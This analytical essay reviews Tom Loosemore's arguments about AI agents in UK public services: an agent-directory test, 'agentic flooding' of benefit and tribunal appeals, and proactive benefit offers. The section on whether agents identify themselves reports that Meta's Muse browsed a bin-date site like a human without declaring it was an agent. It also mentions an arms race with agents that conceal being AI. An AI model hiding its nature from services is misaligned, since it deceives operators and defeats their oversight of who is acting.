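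The agents' main request was for GOV.UK One Login, the government's shared sign-in system, to let them log in and change their owners' address. According to Openclaw, fewer than 1% of the government services it would need used One Login. Instinct replied that it couldn't use the system at all, because One Login's designers hadn't planned for someone to act on another person's behalf. Muse suggested the directory only after Loosemore had steered it away from One Login. All four agents asked for the directory to be comprehensive, trustworthy, up to date and immediately useful.

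Loosemore declared his hypothesis "comprehensively disproved", but the test doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Even if an agent had handled all eight invented house moves perfectly, and the moves had been a random sample, its true failure rate could still have been around 30%. A Claude model marked the answers, although one of the agents was Claude's own Duet. More importantly, he tested whether agents could manage without a directory, not whether they would use one. When he let Muse choose how to look up bin dates in October, it used the API every time, though the site's home page includes a request for agents to do so. Agents may therefore use a purpose-built source when they find one, even if they don't need it.

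The study was still good enough for the decision he faced. It took about a weekend, and it gave him a reason not to build and maintain a directory covering thousands of council services. A finding that would commit government to spending money should meet a higher standard.

The gap between the interviews and the test also shows why user researchers generally trust what people do over what they say they would do. It takes no effort to agree that a service sounds useful, and people often want to please the person asking. In a real task, users have to find the service, understand it and prefer it to what they already do.

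The interviews were still worth doing, because the complaints about One Login pointed to an obstacle that officials can check. Watching agents today can't show what they would do if government removed that obstacle. Loosemore could test the directory more directly by putting a mock version online, giving the agents the same eight house moves, and counting how many agents use the directory.

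## What happens when citizens use AI to apply and appeal

In the second of Loosemore's two waves of change, people behave differently because of a new technology, and this changes the work organisations do. Banking is an example, though not one of his. Banks first used the internet to send statements without paper. Once customers could pay bills online, many stopped visiting branches, and banks had to decide what branches were for.

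In public services, the second wave is claimants using their own AI to find a benefit, fill in the form and draft an appeal if the claim is refused. Departments choose when to buy their own AI tools, but they can't control when claimants start using AI.

### How effort limits demand

Loosemore's argument about friction has three steps:

1. Many public services cope with demand only because applying or appealing takes so much effort that some eligible people give up.
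2. AI removes most of that effort.
3. More people will therefore apply and appeal, even if Parliament changes no law.

The evidence for the first step is good. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) cites a study of Boston, where reports to the city rose by 33% after it introduced a reporting app. The paper also notes that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) bases its benefit budgets on how many eligible people have claimed in the past. Loosemore's examples include parents seeking special needs support. Parents have won close to 100% of their appeals over this support for more than a decade, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies report *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* Some of the parents who gave up probably had good cases too.

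Loosemore tested the second step on his own house. He asked the agent OpenClaw whether his council tax band was fair compared with his neighbours'. It immediately replied that his band was higher than all of theirs and suggested what it could do next. He stopped it there. He wrote in Computer Weekly that with one click, and for about 12p, it would have looked up the neighbours' floor areas and past sale prices, measured their extensions on maps, and submitted a far better appeal than he could write.

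Because he stopped the agent, the experiment shows only that the agent could find a reason to appeal. It might have failed to file the appeal or filed a bad one. The neighbours' bands might be the wrong ones, and a challenge can end with a higher band. But the Valuation Office Agency, which sets the bands, has to deal with bad appeals as well as good ones, so the low price matters even if the appeals are bad.

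An example with invented numbers shows how the caseload could grow. Suppose a department refuses 100,000 claims a year, 10% of those people appeal, and the tribunal can decide 10,000 appeals a year. If AI makes appealing easier and the share rises to 15%, the tribunal receives 15,000 appeals and its queue grows by 5,000 a year, even though the rules and the number of refusals haven't changed. If the appeals also become longer and each takes 20% more time, the tribunal can decide only about 8,300 a year and the queue grows by almost 6,700.

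Suppose the extra appeals are weaker and the success rate falls from 50% to 40%. Of the 15,000 people who appeal, 6,000 will eventually win, compared with 5,000 before. The service is in more trouble, but 1,000 more people a year get what the law entitles them to.

### Schmitz's data on agentic flooding

Chris Schmitz, a doctoral student in Berlin, coined the term "agentic flooding" for such a surge. In a paper with Hammond and Chan, he defines it as a rise in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains a service. "Agentic" is slightly misleading, because they count ordinary chatbots that can search the web as agents.

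The search for examples covered 12 countries and used LLMs and a human reviewer. It began with 2,288 services and ended with 84 cases in which officials or a reputable source had linked a surge to AI. In 87% of these cases, LLMs helped people produce text more easily, and people did the rest themselves. Agents that navigate government websites on their own were "not yet evident". Requests became longer or more complex in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages.

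Services that accept free text seem the most exposed. A French journalist told Loosemore that Britain would suffer first "because you govern in prose".

Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show how common flooding is or how much of it AI caused. They looked only for positive cases, and just 25 of the 84 have figures for volume over time. Some of those figures started rising before ChatGPT came out. An official who receives more and better-written letters may blame AI for an increase that has another cause. The same caution applies to a Labour Party caseworker's estimate that half the emails she receives involve AI. Her estimate appears in Kommersant's *The Guardian* (2026), a Russian summary of the Guardian's report.

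Schmitz and his colleagues also describe the effects so far as moderate and think services are unlikely to collapse, whereas Loosemore writes that a system based on written claims "drowns".

### Benefit appeals since 2022

Loosemore took his main statistic from Schmitz's online dashboard. He wrote that benefit appeals had risen by over 60% since 2022, when the first AI tools for benefit claims appeared, and that this rise came before AI agents arrived at the end of 2025.

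Official figures don't fit this account well. Benefit appeals stayed roughly level from spring 2022 until September 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). The recent rise began the next quarter. The table combines the ministry's figures, including those in the June edition of *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), with the autumn figure from Benefits and Work's *Almost 100,000 wait for appeal as success rates fall*.

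| Quarter | Benefit appeals | A year earlier | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 38,000 | about 34,000 | 12% |
| January to March 2026 | 45,000 | about 34,000 | 32% |
| April to June 2026 | 46,000 | 30,000 | 55% |

The latest quarter Loosemore could have used was October to December 2025. For 38,000 appeals to be a 60% rise, the baseline would have to be below 24,000 a quarter, which suggests it dates from the pandemic or soon after. Appeals were more than 50% below their pre-Covid level, rightsnet (2021) reported. They were already recovering in January to March 2022, when appeals over Personal Independence Payment (PIP), the main disability benefit, rose by 44% and Universal Credit appeals by 95%, according to Benefits and Work's *PIP and UC success rates hold steady, DLA and ESA fall*. ChatGPT came out that November, so it can't explain the recovery.

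An earlier baseline gives a very different result. IFS researchers found that PIP appeals fell from about 95,000 in 2019–20 to about 87,000 in 2025–26, although applications rose by 9%. Claimants must ask DWP to reconsider a decision before they can appeal. Of those DWP turned down again, the share who appealed fell from 52% to 44%. If AI had been making people steadily more willing to challenge decisions, that share should have risen.

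The newest figures support Loosemore's argument better than the one he used. Appeals began to rise at about the time he says agents arrived. The 55% rise exaggerates the change, because April to June 2025 was a low quarter, but 46,000 appeals is still about a third more than the 34,000 in earlier quarters. Appeals over Disability Living Allowance, now mainly a benefit for children, almost tripled in a year.

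However, few people in the UK use agents, so chatbots that help people write are a more likely cause of the rise than agents that act alone. DWP may also have made more decisions or refused more claims. To separate these causes, researchers would need to know what share of refused claimants appealed in each recent quarter, and how many of those who appealed used AI. The ministry's statisticians think it is too early to tell whether the rise will continue.

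Success rates also can't yet show whether AI has brought in many hopeless appeals. Claimants won 60% of the benefit hearings in April to June 2026, the same as a year before, but the cases that the tribunal closed that quarter were 37 weeks old on average, so people lodged most of them before the surge.

### More staff or more friction

Loosemore has talked to dozens of public servants about the problem. He writes that most are trying to add staff or make it harder to apply or appeal, and that most know neither will be enough.

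Loosemore may be too quick to dismiss extra staff. IFS researchers estimate that about 13% more capacity would have stopped the benefit tribunal's backlog growing between 2021–22 and 2024–25. The recent surge is much larger. In April to June 2026, the tribunal received 46,000 cases and closed 31,000, so it would have had to close almost 50% more to keep up. By the end of June, 129,000 cases were waiting.

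DWP would also face fewer appeals if it got more decisions right at the start, whether or not people used AI to appeal. The tribunal overturned about 12,000 of its decisions at hearings that quarter.

Governments can add friction much faster than they can hire judges. In 14 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and his colleagues studied, governments had added friction. Japanese authorities, for instance, blocked some internet addresses from submitting comments to a consultation. British public bodies can already refuse freedom of information requests that are vexatious or cost too much to answer, but Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* points out that these rules weren't designed for machine-written requests.

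The researchers think friction will probably work but will deter poorer and less digitally confident people most. The immigration tribunal already charges a fee, and 17% of the cases it closed in April to June 2026 ended because the person had not paid, up from 9% a year before. The figures don't show how many of those people had a good case.

Loosemore expects an arms race between government and citizens in which both lose. He thinks requiring a phone or video call will help for only a few months, because AI can increasingly handle those too. A ban on citizens using AI would be hard to write, since a disabled person who uses it to deal with the state may be making a reasonable adjustment. He also argues that hard-to-use services never removed people's needs. People who gave up on one service turned up later at another, where helping them cost more.

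### Whether agents identify themselves

A service that can detect AI agents among its visitors could check whom each one acts for, limit repeated requests, or direct agents to an API. Loosemore used WhenIsBins.com to find out whether agents identify themselves.

In *Does Meta's Muse AI Agent try to pretend it's human?*, Loosemore (2026) describes a first test in late September, when a friend in the United States asked Muse for his brother's bin collection dates in the UK. Muse could have used the site's API, but it went through the web pages as a person would and did not declare that it was an agent.

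Over three days in early October, Loosemore ran a bigger test, sending Muse, Instinct and OpenClaw through the same bin-day lookup and running OpenClaw on four models in turn. He labelled the visits and compared Muse's with his own. Muse gave no name when it used its browser, and he could not recognise it on arrival. It did identify itself when it used the API, as the site's API guide asks agents to do. He was pleasantly surprised that the request made a difference.

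He called the work "quick and dirty research". It involved one tester, one Muse account, one Instinct account and one copy of OpenClaw. Muse preferred the website in September but the API in October, so neither test reliably shows how it usually behaves.

In November, Loosemore tried a preview of Claude's Duet. It found the bin dates through a connection he had added to Claude's directory a couple of days earlier. *Duet is a polite agent* (Loosemore, 2026) reports that Duet also identifies itself as an agent when it browses websites, and Anthropic's public guidance confirms this. He hoped that Muse and Instinct would do the same. Since one company has managed it, whether an agent identifies itself probably depends more on policy than on technology.

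A service can reward agents for declaring themselves, as Loosemore does by offering missed-bin reports only through his API. This could work well for honest users, who lose nothing by having their agents declare themselves, but it gives fraudsters no reason to cooperate. Loosemore now regretfully accepts that services are in an arms race with agents that conceal that they are AI.

In *The future of government in an agent-driven world*, Nathan Donaldson, who works at Boost in New Zealand, argues that an agent needs its own identity, which officials can trace to a citizen and to the powers that citizen gave it. He guesses that people will soon let agents renew a fishing licence but will hesitate for a long time over welfare, immigration and justice. But people already use chatbots to write court claims and benefit appeals, and identifying agents won't help officials spot a letter that someone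 copies from a chatbot and sends themselves. Watermarks in AI text might help, but Loosemore notes that the EU rule requiring them doesn't cover Britain, and that open models people run themselves may not add them.

Government may have a little time to prepare. Meta loses money on Muse's users and has said it won't expand the agent fully until it is ten times cheaper to run. Loosemore thinks that could take about a year.

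### Making people an offer

Loosemore would prefer that fewer people had to apply. Most British services use what he calls a declarative model, in which a person makes a claim and the state decides whether to believe it. He suggests moving to proactive confirmation, in which the state uses data it holds to make an offer and the person corrects any mistakes. He says that the state pension mostly works like this already and that tax returns are moving in the same direction.

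Amina, an imaginary claimant, receives Universal Credit and looks after her disabled father. Carers like her may also be entitled to Carer's Allowance, but the Bingham Centre (2024) reported that Universal Credit's digital system doesn't detect this and leaves claimants to raise it themselves. Under the declarative model, Amina gets the allowance only if she discovers it, fills in another form and persuades an official that she qualifies. An AI agent could do most of this work for her, but it could also write an equally convincing claim for someone who isn't a carer.

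Under proactive confirmation, DWP would notice that Amina has low earnings and lives with a man who receives a disability benefit. It would tell her that she may be entitled to the allowance and ask her to confirm the details. She would not have to write a case, and a stranger could not get an offer by using a good chatbot to write one. But the allowance requires at least 35 hours of caring a week, and DWP has no record of how many hours she spends. It would still have to take her word or ask for evidence, so part of the declarative model would remain.

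Amina's case also shows why consent is difficult. The offer would reveal to her that her father receives a disability benefit, so DWP might need his consent as well as hers. Loosemore says the state should use people's data with their consent, but someone who depends on a benefit may not feel free to refuse. Those who do refuse will need another way to claim, and people could use AI to flood that route with claims too.

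Many claimants also have reason not to trust DWP with more data. According to *UK*, an Amnesty International press release about the department's use of AI, intrusive data practices have led to disproportionate monitoring of disadvantaged communities. Officials could use the same records to offer Amina money or to investigate her.

DWP could also make mistakes when deciding whom to offer money. The New Statesman (2024) reported that two-thirds of the benefit claims a DWP algorithm flagged as high-risk were legitimate. Checking for fraud differs from offering money, but both depend on drawing the right conclusions from records. Amina can correct an offer that is too low, but if DWP's records have her father at an old address, she will receive no offer and may never know that she missed one. People whose lives are hardest to follow in official records, such as those who move often, would probably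 miss out most.

Loosemore acknowledges harms beyond the loss of officials' discretion. He expects government to severely curtail the right to appeal, because AI will appeal by default. He predicts that any remaining appeals will require a fee, a lawyer or some other hurdle, and says this will cause "real suffering for people who had a case". That could be a lot of people, since claimants currently win 67% of PIP tribunal hearings.

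Reform on this scale would also be slow. Schmitz and his colleagues point out that large redesigns often need new laws and can take decades. Governments had redesigned something in 13 of the 84 cases, but every change was small. The researchers therefore think that fees and other barriers may become the usual response because they are quick. Loosemore hopes the crisis will finally bring fundamental reform. Yet Loosemore (2026) says in *AI won't rescue your organisation from itself* that he is deeply suspicious of transformation programmes. Moving most benefits to offers would need a very large one. DWP could start with carers, since it runs both Universal Credit and Carer's Allowance and would not need another department's agreement.
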